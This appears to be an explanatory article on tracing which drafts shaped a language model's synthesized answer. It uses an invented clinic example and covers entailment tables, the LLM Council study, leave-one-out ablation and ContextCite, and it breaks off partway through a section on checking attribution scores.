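# Tracing which drafts shaped a language model's synthesized answer

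## How a model turns several drafts into one answer

Draft tracing is the attempt to find out which drafts a statement in an AI system's answer relied on. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many systems now call such a model several times per question. They have it write several drafts, or divide the work among several copies of it, and a final call merges the results. The user sees only the merged answer, so if a sentence in it is wrong, they can't tell whether the mistake came from one draft, several drafts, or the merging.

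A *draft* here means any text that a system writes before its final answer, such as a parallel attempt, an agent's report or an earlier version. The *synthesizer* is the model call that reads the drafts and writes the final answer. A *synthesized answer* is new text that the synthesizer writes from several drafts. A *claim* is one checkable statement in a draft or an answer. A *trace* is the result of any method that links claims in the answer to drafts.

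### Where the drafts come from

The simplest system asks a model the same question several times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers differ, and the synthesizer reads all of them. A common variant gives each copy of the model a different part of the task. The copies are then agents, meaning models that work through many steps and can use tools such as web search. OpenAI offers this with its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. A root agent splits up the task, subagents work on the parts at the same time (up to three by default), and the root agent writes the final response from what they return. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, works similarly. Its main agent sends out subagents, for example to search a large codebase, and each returns only a summary of what it found, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026).

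Parallel drafts need not be independent. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents post findings to a shared directory while working. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of these agents matched the success rate of four times as many isolated agents. This sharing also makes tracing harder, because one agent's discovery can appear in every agent's draft.

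Agents can also work in a chain, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input at a *handoff*. Anthropic's example is a security system in which a triage agent sorts incoming alerts, other agents investigate them, and another decides on a response. Chains also form inside the root-and-subagent design, because OpenAI's subagents can create more subagents. A tester working under a reviewer sends its report to the reviewer, and the root agent may see only the reviewer's account of it. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear when findings must pass through a lead agent several times.

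The remaining arrangement is repeated revision. One model call writes a draft, another checks it against set criteria and returns a list of problems, and the loop repeats until the text passes the check or the system reaches a limit. All the drafts are versions of one text, and a sentence from the first may still appear, reworded, in the fifth.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines parallel drafting with revision. It starts with a population of N drafts, from which the system draws N random groups of K drafts each. For every group, the model receives the question and those K drafts and writes an improved one. The N new texts replace the old population, and the process repeats. After the last round, the system picks one text at random or takes a majority vote. With K = 1, the procedure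 reduces to a model revising its own work. With 16 drafts, groups of four and ten steps, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 from 37.8% to 59.3%. Under these settings, a text in the second population draws on four drafts, and one in the third can descend from all sixteen originals.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older design of this family, which arranged six different open models in layers. Every model in a layer received all the answers from the previous layer and wrote a new one, and a single model wrote the final text. The merging prompt instructed each model to be critical of the answers it received and not simply to replicate them. This instruction is sensible for quality, but it also tends to remove the drafts' wording, which is the easiest clue to follow when tracing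 their influence.

### Selecting and synthesizing

Some systems return one draft unchanged instead of merging several. They choose it by majority vote, by a score or by asking a model to judge. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a strict version in which the judging model must name one attempt by its number and the system uses that attempt's answer verbatim. The rule was adopted because free-form synthesizers tended to solve the problem again and produce a new answer, often a wrong one, that no attempt contained. Selection makes the origin of the words certain, though the other drafts may still have affected which one was chosen.

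In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) treat selection and synthesis as two skills that one model can learn. They define *selection* as recognising and adopting the correct draft when there is one, and *synthesis* as finding mistakes, filling gaps or combining partial ideas to produce a correct solution that appears in none of the drafts. Their synthesizer, AggLM, is a small model that takes a mathematics problem and eight drafts as input. During training it received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

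On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, single attempts were right 35.7% of the time, a majority vote over eight attempts 45.9%, and AggLM 50.0%. These figures do not prove that AggLM synthesized anything, because at least one of the eight drafts was correct 61.4% of the time and a perfect selector would have matched that score. The two worked examples that Zhao and colleagues print are better evidence. In one, all the drafts were wrong (their answers included 15, 28 and 508), and AggLM arrived at the correct answer, 510. In the other, about making change with coins, one draft had the correct answer, 610, and AggLM adopted it after comparing it with rivals, but wrote its own explanation. Selection here means keeping a draft's answer, while the text around it may change.

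When a synthesizer gives a correct answer that no draft contained, it may have solved the problem itself without using the drafts. Farmanfarmaian (2026) tested this in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* by giving a 4-billion-parameter model either the problem with four drafts or the problem alone. When all four drafts were wrong, the model was right 15.5% of the time with them and 27.7% without them. When at least two were correct, it was right 88.7% of the time with the drafts and 59.7% without them. The model's successes on all-wrong sets are therefore poor evidence of recombination, since it did better without the drafts. But it could recombine drafts in a constructed task whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each in a different wrong draft. It scored 76.7% with the drafts and zero without them. These results come from one small model and sixty competition problems, and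 a larger or specially trained synthesizer might make much better use of bad drafts.

For long reports there is often no single answer to vote on, and writing a new text has a clearer benefit. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, merged eight research runs by the model GLM-4.7-Flash. On ResearchRubrics, a set of open-ended research questions, a single run averaged 37.5 points, choosing the run in which the model expressed the most confidence gave 37.7, and the synthesizer scored 45.3. The full records of the runs were too long to read at once, so the synthesizer used tools to fetch the final reports, search a run for keywords and open selected passages. A log of those lookups helps with tracing, because a passage the synthesizer never opened can have reached the answer only through something else it read.

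### The clinic example

In an invented example, a clinic treated 400 patients last year and 420 this year, a rise of 5%. An AI system writes three drafts of a summary of the clinic's year. All three give last year's figure correctly, but for this year, drafts A and B give 480 and only draft C gives the correct 420. The synthesizer merges the three drafts and writes in the final answer that patient numbers "rose by a fifth".

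The figure 480 does not appear in the answer. But 480 is exactly a fifth more than 400, and the answer still contains a phrase derived from that wrong figure. The phrase gives no number of patients to check against the clinic's books.

The phrase probably came from draft A or B. But a synthesizer would also have written the same words if it had relied on draft C, calculated a rise of 5%, and then mistaken 5% for one fifth.

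### Probabilities and attention

Deciding between such explanations can require looking at how the model produces a word. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on its input and the text it has written so far. The system then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After "patient numbers rose by a", the model might assign "fifth" a probability of 0.6 and divide the rest among "twentieth", "little" and thousands of other tokens.

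A *log-probability* is the logarithm of such a number. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative ones: with natural logarithms, 0.6 becomes about −0.51 and 0.06 about −2.81. The reason for using logarithms is practical. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes minute, whereas logarithms turn the product into a sum:

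log P(claim | input) = log p(token 1 | input) + log p(token 2 | input, token 1) + …

Log-probabilities also make comparisons easy to read. Suppose "fifth" had a probability of 0.6 when the synthesizer's input contained all three drafts and 0.06 when it contained only draft C. The log-probabilities would differ by 2.3, which means a factor of ten whatever the starting probability.

The model computes *attention weights* before it computes those probabilities. Most current language models keep a long list of numbers for every token in the text and update the lists layer by layer. In each update, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens. A head scores how relevant each token up to that point is to the current one, and converts the scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.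 If a head gives 0.4 of its weight to the "480" in draft A while the model is computing "fifth", then 40% of what that head passes on comes from that position. Later layers may not use that information, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, each with its own weights.

### Influence and support

"Which draft did this come from?" can be a question about influence or about support. A draft *influences* a claim if the claim would have been less (or more) likely without the draft. Researchers also call this contributive attribution. A draft *supports* a claim if it states or implies the claim, whether or not the model used it. This is called corroborative attribution. A reader can check support by comparing the draft with the answer, but can't determine influence from the texts alone, because it depends on what the model would have written without the draft.

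A text can influence a model's answer without supporting it. In a further test, Farmanfarmaian replaced the drafts with solutions of similar length to other problems, which neither stated nor implied anything about the problem at hand. The model's accuracy was 16.4 percentage points lower than when it saw the problem alone, so the unrelated solutions, or the longer prompt, made correct answers less likely. Of 192 wrong answers, 104 matched a number that appeared in one of the unrelated solutions.

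Conversely, a draft can support an answer without influencing it. Farmanfarmaian took wrong answers from runs in which the model saw no drafts and compared them with sets of four wrong drafts for the same problems. On AIME, 37% of the wrong answers matched an answer in the set, and on HMMT, another competition, 51% did. The matching drafts supported these answers by stating them, but cannot have influenced them because the model never saw the drafts. A model tends to repeat its mistakes when it attempts a problem again, so agreement between an answer and a draft by the same model is weaker evidence of influence than it looks.

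In the clinic example, drafts A and B support "rose by a fifth", since 400 and 480 together imply it, while draft C contradicts it. A reader can tell this from the texts, but not whether A, B or both influenced the phrase. How far anyone can settle that depends on what they can inspect.

### What a tracer may have access to

A tracer who has only the text of the answer and the drafts can establish which drafts support the answer and make an informed guess about which ones influenced it. Both tasks require the drafts, so a user who received only the finished answer can't do either.

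*Repeated runs* allow experiments. A tracer who can rerun the synthesizer with the same instructions can remove drafts A and B from its input (ablation) and see whether "a fifth" still appears. Because the output varies by chance, the tracer needs multiple runs with the drafts and multiple runs without them.

Measuring *token probabilities* makes the same experiment more sensitive, because the probability of "fifth" can change even when the printed word stays the same. This requires computing the probability of an existing sentence, which not every commercial service will do.

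The company that runs a model can inspect its *internals*, including attention weights, and so can anyone working with a model whose weights can be downloaded.

Commercial systems do not always fit into one of these levels. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, a developer can log the text that each subagent outputs, labelled with the subagent's name. The messages between agents are encrypted, so the developer can see only the sender and recipient, and summaries of the models' reasoning are not available in this mode. The developer may therefore have every draft but be unable to confirm exactly what the root agent had read when it wrote the answer.

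## Comparing the answer with the drafts, claim by claim

Tracing a synthesized answer takes the fewest resources when it uses only the text of the answer and the drafts. The tracer splits the answer into claims and searches each draft for passages on the same subject as each claim. The tracer then tests whether those passages *entail* the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. The results go into a table with a row for each claim and a column for each draft. A person can do this by hand for a short answer. For a long one, a language model usually splits the answer into claims, and the same model or a smaller one trained for the purpose tests for entailment.

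### Splitting the answer

One sentence often contains several claims. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a method for splitting such sentences into separate claims, gives the example of a sentence that reports both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. If one draft mentions only the stimulus and another only the unemployment rate, someone who checks the whole sentence against each draft will find that neither supports it.

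Each claim also has to make sense by itself. "It fell to 3.8%" is useless for matching until someone replaces "it" with the thing that fell. Models are fairly good at writing self-contained claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) hand-checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from long answers and found one that misstated the original and 13 that a reader could not understand without the surrounding text. A similar check of veterinary answers in *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 passages. Most were minor, but in five passages the meaning had shifted slightly. Such shifts are the main worry for tracing, because a tracer who tests a slightly different claim may pick the wrong draft without noticing.

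*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting text into small claims improved fact-checking when each claim came with its own evidence and the verdicts on the small claims were reliable. Otherwise, splitting could make no difference or make results worse. So it is better to look for a separate passage for each claim than to test every claim against a whole draft. But the passage can't be too narrow. A synthesizer mostly rewords its sources, and *Where did you get that?* (2025) found that entailment models gave low probabilities to reworded summary sentences, which drew on more of the source's sentences than copied ones did.

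### What counts as support

Readers can disagree about whether a draft implies a claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposes a test. A sentence *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides a passage *P* with it and an ordinary listener would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". In draft tracing, *P* is a passage from a draft.

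The test works on standalone propositions, which are declarative sentences that a reader can understand knowing only when they were written. "He was 25 years old" needs more context to be understood. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and raters compare this longer version with the source. A paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the sentence, even though it doesn't mention the number 25.

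Judging whether a source supports a sentence can therefore require arithmetic and background knowledge. In another of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. A rater has to add the numbers and know that those films make up the trilogy.

Rashkin and colleagues had five people rate each example in two stages. The raters first saw the text without its source and decided whether they could understand all of it. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the text. This order matters because people who can see the source tend to use it to fill the gaps in an unclear sentence. Under the instructions, text failed if it changed even a slight detail of the source.

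The definition does not depend on whether the source is correct. This is useful for tracing, because the tracer wants to find the draft behind a claim even when both are wrong.

### Finding "rose by a fifth"

In the clinic example, the answer's phrase becomes the standalone proposition "The clinic treated a fifth more patients this year than last year." It contains two claims, that the number of patients rose and that it rose by one fifth.

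| Claim in the answer | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic treated more patients this year than last year | supports | supports | supports |
| The rise was one fifth | supports (400 to 480) | supports (400 to 480) | contradicts (400 to 420) |

Draft C supports half of the phrase, which a single verdict on the whole phrase would have hidden. If the answer had also attributed the rise to longer opening hours, and no draft mentioned opening hours, the row for that claim would show no support. We can expect rows like this. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a test from October 2026 in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI hallucinated at rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising documents they were given.

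Word overlap can't produce this table. Suppose draft A contains the sentence "The clinic treated 400 patients last year and 480 this year", and draft C has the same sentence with 420. Neither sentence shares a word with the answer's claim "Patient numbers rose by a fifth". A program that treats "patient" and "patients" as the same word finds that one match in both drafts. The drafts differ only in a number that the answer doesn't contain, so every measure based on shared words gives them the same score.

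An arithmetic check does separate them. The tracer takes this year's and last year's figures from each draft and calculates the rise:

drafts A and B: (480 − 400) / 400 = 0.20

draft C: (420 − 400) / 400 = 0.05

The check has to compare the right quantities. A draft with 20 numbers has 380 ordered pairs, and some pair may well differ by a fifth by chance.

An entailment checker can make the same inference without a formula, but these checkers are known to make mistakes with numbers. *NumPert* (2025) changed the numbers in claims in six ways, including approximating them and turning them into ranges, and found that models checking the claims were prone to errors. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) found the same weakness and reduced it substantially by training models on altered examples. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume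 Tabular Data* (2026), the model Llama 3.3 often marked claims about data tables false because of any rounding at all, until the researchers changed its instructions to allow small differences. If drafts A and B had given 483 patients, the rise would have been 20.75%, and a checker that strict might have found no draft that supported "a fifth". A tracer should decide beforehand how much rounding to accept.

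The choice of checker matters less than one might expect. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes earlier work in which small specialised checkers came close to much larger models. It also notes that two equally accurate checkers can be wrong about different claims, so it is worth running two and reviewing their disagreements by hand. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing numbers of factual errors in answers and checked whether each method's score fell accordingly. Using a language model to split the sentences and a dedicated entailment model to check them tracked the errors better than using a language model as judge. The judges included the small Gemma 3 4B, so the ranking may not hold for the strongest current models.

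### What overlap can still do

Matching words is a reasonable first step when the drafts resemble each other. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm designed for aligning protein sequences to line up several drafts word by word and find the text they all share. A language model then compares only the stretches in between, identifying those that mean the same thing in different words. The resulting graph represents each draft as a path, so a tracer can see which drafts contain a given passage. The method used a language model as judge over 80% less than other methods did.

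This works because models trained to be helpful tend to use similar wording when they answer the same question repeatedly. In sets of five short biographies, the biographies in each set shared an average of seven stretches of text, each about eight words long. But 28% of the shared stretches consisted only of words like "the" and "of", and 6 of 100 sets had no shared stretch. Drafts by different models would probably have less in common.

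In an early attempt to relate a synthesized answer to its drafts, Wang and colleagues also relied on overlap. Their Mixture-of-Agents paper measured how similar the answer was to each draft using BLEU, a score that counts shared runs of words. For each question, they ranked the drafts by similarity and by quality, as judged by GPT-4, and found that the two rankings were positively correlated. They got the same result with two other text-similarity measures and concluded that the synthesizer tends to incorporate the best drafts.

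The correlation is weaker evidence than that. Good answers to the same question resemble one another, so a good merged answer would resemble the best drafts to some extent even if the synthesizer had ignored them. The paper's worked example has the same problem. For a question about the song "Smooth", Wang and colleagues underlined expressions that the merged answer shared with particular drafts, including "signature guitar work" from the draft by Qwen1.5-110B. The synthesizer was also Qwen1.5-110B, and might have used that phrase without any draft. The fact that the song spent 12 weeks at the top of the American chart appeared in the draft by another model, WizardLM, which makes that draft a more convincing source, though not a certain one.

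A full entailment table shares this limitation, because it shows which drafts support a claim, not which ones influenced it. If the synthesizer had misread draft C, a reviewer using the table would check drafts A and B instead.

### The LLM Council study

The most detailed comparison of answers with their drafts comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. Their system has three steps:

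1. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each write a draft, without web search and without seeing one another's work.
2. A fourth model, Grok 4.6, acts as analyst. It reads the drafts, labelled A, B and C, and writes notes under seven headings. These include the drafts' claims with their labels, points of agreement and disagreement, calculations, the sources that the drafts name, and an outline for the answer. The instructions also ask for reasons when the analyst excludes a claim.
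3. A separate call to Grok 4.6, the writer, receives the question and the notes and writes the final answer.

The writer model receives the notes but not the drafts, so any detail in the final answer must have come through the notes or from the model's own knowledge. The system saves the notes, which average 7,150 words, compared with 4,746 for the final answers.

The researchers ran the system on the 100 research tasks of DRACO, a benchmark that lists criteria for each task, such as a particular fact that a good answer should contain. Another model, DeepSeek Flash, scored every draft and final answer from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and a score of at least 3 counted as meeting it. For comparison, Grok 4.6 also merged the same three drafts in a single call without notes, which is called direct fusion. The table shows how often the final answer met a criterion, grouped by how many drafts had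 met it.

| Drafts that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Final answer with notes | Direct fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

At least one draft had met 2,284 of the 2,305 criteria that the final answers met. But when only one draft met a criterion, the final answer missed it about half the time. The clinic example is such a case, since only one draft had the correct figure, 420.

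These rates again measure support. A criterion that all three drafts meet is probably easy, and Grok might have met it without them. Grok also answered the 100 questions alone, which provides some evidence of influence. It averaged 50.2 points alone and 69.1 when it merged the drafts directly. The drafts as a group probably made a large difference, though the solo answers were only about half as long. The comparison can't show which draft influenced which claim.

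The saved notes come closer to that. Wu and colleagues used them to trace two tasks. The first was about New Zealand's structural-steel market. GPT's draft had a table of employment by year, and Claude's proposed ways to estimate a series that official statistics didn't cover. The analyst wrote in the notes, "Present A's year table as a triangulation range, not official", and the final answer introduced the figures as "a triangulation range, not a verbatim Stats NZ extract". The label A refers to GPT's draft, and the distinctive wording shared by the notes and the answer connects the two. The answer scored 88.1, higher than all three drafts.

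In the second task, about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, the answer scored 57.4, slightly below the worst draft. It gave no firm ranking of insurers because, according to the notes, the analyst had excluded ranking two named insurers as "best" without a comparison of their policy wording. A tracer with only the drafts and the answer would have seen that the ranking was missing, but not that the analyst had left it out on purpose.

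The same task shows a weakness in the percentages. The notes contained a list of items to request from insurers' past claims, and the writer copied it almost word for word. The judge still gave it 2 out of 4 because the criterion required the answer to present the items as case studies or summaries obtained under a confidentiality agreement. The percentages therefore counted the list as lost, even though its text was in the answer.

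Each system also wrote only one answer per task, so it is unknown how much the rates would vary on a second run. One model did all the scoring, and when a second model judged 30 of the tasks, the two agreed on only 22 of them about whether the notes had helped. The answers with notes scored 1.87 points higher on average than direct fusion, but the provider had returned two different version labels for Grok. On the 68 tasks where the labels matched, direct fusion was ahead by 1.69 points. Taking notes also required about three times as much output from the model. It is unclear whether the notes improve the answer, so the case for them rests on what a reviewer can learn from them. They are also free text, so a program can't follow them as reliably as a structured provenance record.

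### Errors that a text quotes in order to reject them

A matching program can find a wrong figure in a text that argues against that figure. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) describes how this mistake produced a false result in his own research. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. The agents exchanged no messages in one condition and saw everything the others wrote in another. A model judged their outputs on six facts and flagged any statement incompatible with the correct value. The average share of flagged facts was 0.289 without messages and 0.554 with them. Rodrigues had interpreted an earlier result of this kind as contamination, with one agent's error spreading to its teammates.

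But the judge also flagged sentences in which an agent had noticed the error, such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona." Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel the facts in the saved outputs, separating wrong values that were asserted from those only attributed to another source. The planner and the adviser had written 50 outputs after seeing the wrong destination. None asserted it, 49 attributed it to another source, and one gave the correct destination. Across all six facts, sharing messages raised the rate at which outputs mentioned wrong values by 0.200, but the rate at which they asserted them changed by −0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

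Some errors from the drafts may still end up in the answer. When the agents ran on a Llama model, 2 of 40 outputs asserted the wrong destination. In later trials, the rate of asserted errors fell when two judges had to agree on a label and rose slightly when either judge was enough. No human has yet checked the labels.

A tracing program can mistake a mention of a claim for an assertion of it, in either the answer or a draft. If an answer reads "two drafts gave 480 patients, but the correct figure is 420", the program might report that the answer adopted 480 from drafts A and B. If draft C mentions 480 only to correct it, the program might list C as support for the error. Rodrigues recommends labelling each fact as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. A tracer can apply those labels to both the drafts and the answer before matching them. This takes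 no more model calls than asking whether a text contradicts a fact.

### A correct answer from wrong drafts

When all the drafts are wrong but the synthesized answer is correct, comparing only final answers can't show which drafts shaped it. *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints an example in full. In the paper's system, several model calls, called reviewers, read a set of solutions and write new ones, repeating the process until all the reviewers agree.

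The problem was to count the ways of placing white and black chips on a 5 × 5 grid, with at most one chip per cell, so that all chips in a row or column have the same colour and there is no room for another chip. Every row and column must then contain a chip and so have a colour. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to colour five rows and five columns. But a white row needs a white column to cross, or it would have no chips, so the colours among the rows must be the same as those among the columns. Everything can be white, everything can be black, or both colours can appear on both sides, which gives

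1 + 1 + (2⁵ − 2)² = 902.

In the first round, the four reviewers answered 1,024, 13,806, 1,024 and 122. In the second, two of them answered 902, and in the third all four did.

No first-round draft has 902 as its answer, but two of them contain the number. The draft with the answer 13,806 has the correct solution as an intermediate step, 1 + 1 + 900 = 902 arrangements with no empty row or column. It then adds arrangements with empty rows or columns, which the problem rules out. One of the drafts with the answer 1,024 has 902 in a list of rejected "other proposed counts". Wen and colleagues describe all the starting solutions as incorrect, but this list suggests that 902 had been proposed in an even earlier solution.

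To find these connections, a tracer has to split the drafts into claims too, and note whether each number is a result, an intermediate step or something the draft rejects. Matching numbers alone would also have produced a false connection, because the correct count is 1,024 minus 122, and the fourth reviewer had answered 122 after counting something else.

It is harder to say whether the calculation in the 13,806 draft influenced the reviewers who found 902. In one reviewer's recorded reasoning, the derivation of 902 comes before the first mention that the number appears in that draft. This order suggests that the reviewer solved the problem independently, but its input had included the draft from the start. A better test would be to rerun the second round without that draft and see how often 902 still appears.

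## Removing a draft and measuring the effect on the answer

A table of support shows which drafts agree with a claim. The most direct way to test which ones influenced it is *ablation*, which means removing a draft from the synthesizer's input, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring whether the claim becomes less likely.

### Rescoring and rerunning

There are two ways to measure the change. *Rescoring* keeps the answer the synthesizer already wrote. The tracer gives the model its original instructions, the remaining drafts and the answer up to the claim, then has it compute the probability of the claim's exact words. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) applies this to AI search, measuring how much a finished response's log-probability per token drops when one document is removed. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, so each measurement takes a single pass. Repeating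 it gives practically the same number.

In *rerunning*, the synthesizer writes new answers from the remaining drafts, and the tracer counts how often the claim reappears. This works with any service that returns text. It needs a rule for recognizing the claim, because a new answer may reword it, for example from "rose by a fifth" to "20% more patients". The entailment test used to compare claims with drafts can serve as that rule.

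The two procedures can disagree. Suppose that without draft A the synthesizer would usually write "by 20%". Rescoring would show a large drop for the words "by a fifth", even though the synthesizer would still make the same claim. Rerunning would count both wordings and show little change.

Rescoring can also miss a draft's influence. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we remove the source that contains the birth year, the second sentence remains about as likely as before, because the model can still read the first. In the clinic example, an answer might say "The clinic treated 480 patients, up from 400" just before "a rise of a fifth". All three drafts would then score close to zero for the later phrase. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and leaving that reasoning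 in place during rescoring hides the drafts' influence in the same way. Rerunning avoids the problem because the model writes everything again. A tracer who can only rescore should score the earlier sentence as well.

The number of words scored at once also affects the measurement. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) removes earlier steps from the record of an agent's run to see which ones led to a later action, and averages the log-probability over the tokens of that action. Averaging makes long and short texts comparable, but it dilutes a change in one word. If a sentence has 20 tokens and only the probability of "fifth" drops, from 0.6 to 0.06, the total log-probability falls by 2.3 but the average falls by only 0.115. When a claim depends on one word or number, scoring just that part works better.

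### Leave-one-out

The simplest plan is to remove each draft in turn while keeping all the others. This is *leave-one-out*, and the score of a draft is

score(draft) = P(claim | all drafts) − P(claim | all drafts except this one).

Like most researchers, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) use log-probabilities in *AttriBoT*. The table below uses plain probabilities because they are easier to read in a small example. It gives invented values for the clinic answer under every combination of drafts the synthesizer could have received.

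| Drafts in the input | Probability of "rose by a fifth" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| A | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 |
| C | 0.00 |
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

The leave-one-out scores are:

draft A: 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

draft B: 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

draft C: 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10

Drafts A and B, which gave the wrong figure of 480, made the phrase more likely. Draft C, the only draft with the correct figure, made it less likely, as we would hope. Comparing the texts left open whether the synthesizer had misread draft C. The table makes that explanation very unlikely, because the phrase has a probability of 0.00 with draft C alone.

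Draft A's score of 0.20 is the difference A makes when B and C are also present, and B repeats A's mistake. With no other drafts present, adding A raises the probability from 0.00 to 0.80. The score therefore does not mean that A accounts for a fifth of the claim.

Leave-one-out takes one pass with all the drafts and one more with each draft removed, so the clinic example needs four. Scoring every sentence of several long drafts could take hundreds. Liu and colleagues combined several shortcuts to reduce the computation. They reused the model's computations for the text before the removed part, scored whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the most important ones, and used a smaller model for the scoring. Together these shortcuts made the calculation in some cases at least 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. Scores from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters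 correlated at 0.88 to 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that had written the responses. The small models came from the same family as the large one, so this is weak evidence that an open model could stand in for an unrelated commercial one.

### How many reruns are enough

A tracer who can't get probabilities has to estimate them by counting. Suppose that the synthesizer runs 20 times with all three drafts and 20 times without draft A, and that the claim appears in 16 of the first set of answers and 12 of the second. The estimates are 0.80 and 0.60, exactly the values in the table. The standard error of their difference is

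√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 20) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

The difference of 0.20 is only 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with draft A having no influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the 5% significance level, the tracer would need about 80 reruns per condition. Detecting draft C's smaller effect, the difference between 0.80 and 0.90, would take about 200 per condition.

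Large effects are much easier to find. The claim would appear in about 16 of 20 answers with all the drafts, and in almost none if the tracer removed both A and B. Twenty reruns are therefore enough to show that the error came from A or B, but not to measure how much each contributed.

Many services let the user switch off the randomness, so that the model always picks the most likely token, but this can hide a draft's influence. If "fifth" has a probability of 0.80 with all the drafts and 0.60 without draft A, it is the most likely token both times, and the answer doesn't change. A single rerun without randomness shows only whether removing a draft changed which token was most likely.

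### ContextCite

Instead of removing one source at a time, ContextCite removes many at random and then works out which removals mattered. A *source* is any part of the input that the tracer wants to score, such as a draft, a paragraph or, in most of the experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a sentence. The method has six steps:

1. Split the input into *d* sources.
2. Toss a fair coin for each source and remove it if the coin comes up tails.
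3. Rescore the statement with only the remaining sources in the input. Call the resulting probability *f*.
4. Convert *f* to a logit, log(*f* / (1 − *f*)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the sources that were present: *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, with one term for each of the *d* sources, where *v* is 1 for a source that was present and 0 for one that was not.
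6. Read each weight *w* as the attribution score of its source.

The clinic table shows why step 4 is useful. An ordinary linear fit to its eight probabilities gives drafts A and B a weight of 0.425 each, draft C a weight of −0.125, and a starting value *b* of 0.20. A's weight is the average probability in the four rows that include A (0.775) minus the average in the four that don't (0.35). This weight is about twice A's leave-one-out score because the fit also uses the rows without B. But for A and B together the formula predicts 0.20 + 0.425 + 0.425 = 1.05, and a probability can't exceed 1. Logits have no such limits. A probability of 0.5 becomes a logit of 0, 0.8 becomes 1.39, and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

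Step 5 fits the weights with LASSO, which balances accurate prediction against keeping the sum of the weights' absolute values small. This sets most weights to exactly zero. Without this constraint, 32 measurements could not determine 98 weights. LASSO works if only a few sources matter for any one statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true of the summaries and answers they examined. In theory, the number of removals needed then grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

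In their main worked example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence text. A good fit needed only 32 random removals. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the effect. The measured logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

That additivity is less likely to hold for drafts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information, as drafts that answer the same question normally do. They recommend leaving a few removals out of the fit and checking how well the formula predicts their effects. With only three whole drafts, the formula is unnecessary because there are only eight combinations to measure directly. ContextCite becomes useful when the tracer wants to know which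 sentences in the drafts mattered.

### Checking attribution scores

Nobody knows the true influence of each sentence in advance, so researchers test influence scores by checking how well the scores predict the effects of removing sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of this.

The *top-k log-probability drop* is the fall in the log-probability of the statement after removing the *k* sources with the highest scores:

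log P(statement | all sources) − log P(statement | all sources except the top *k*).

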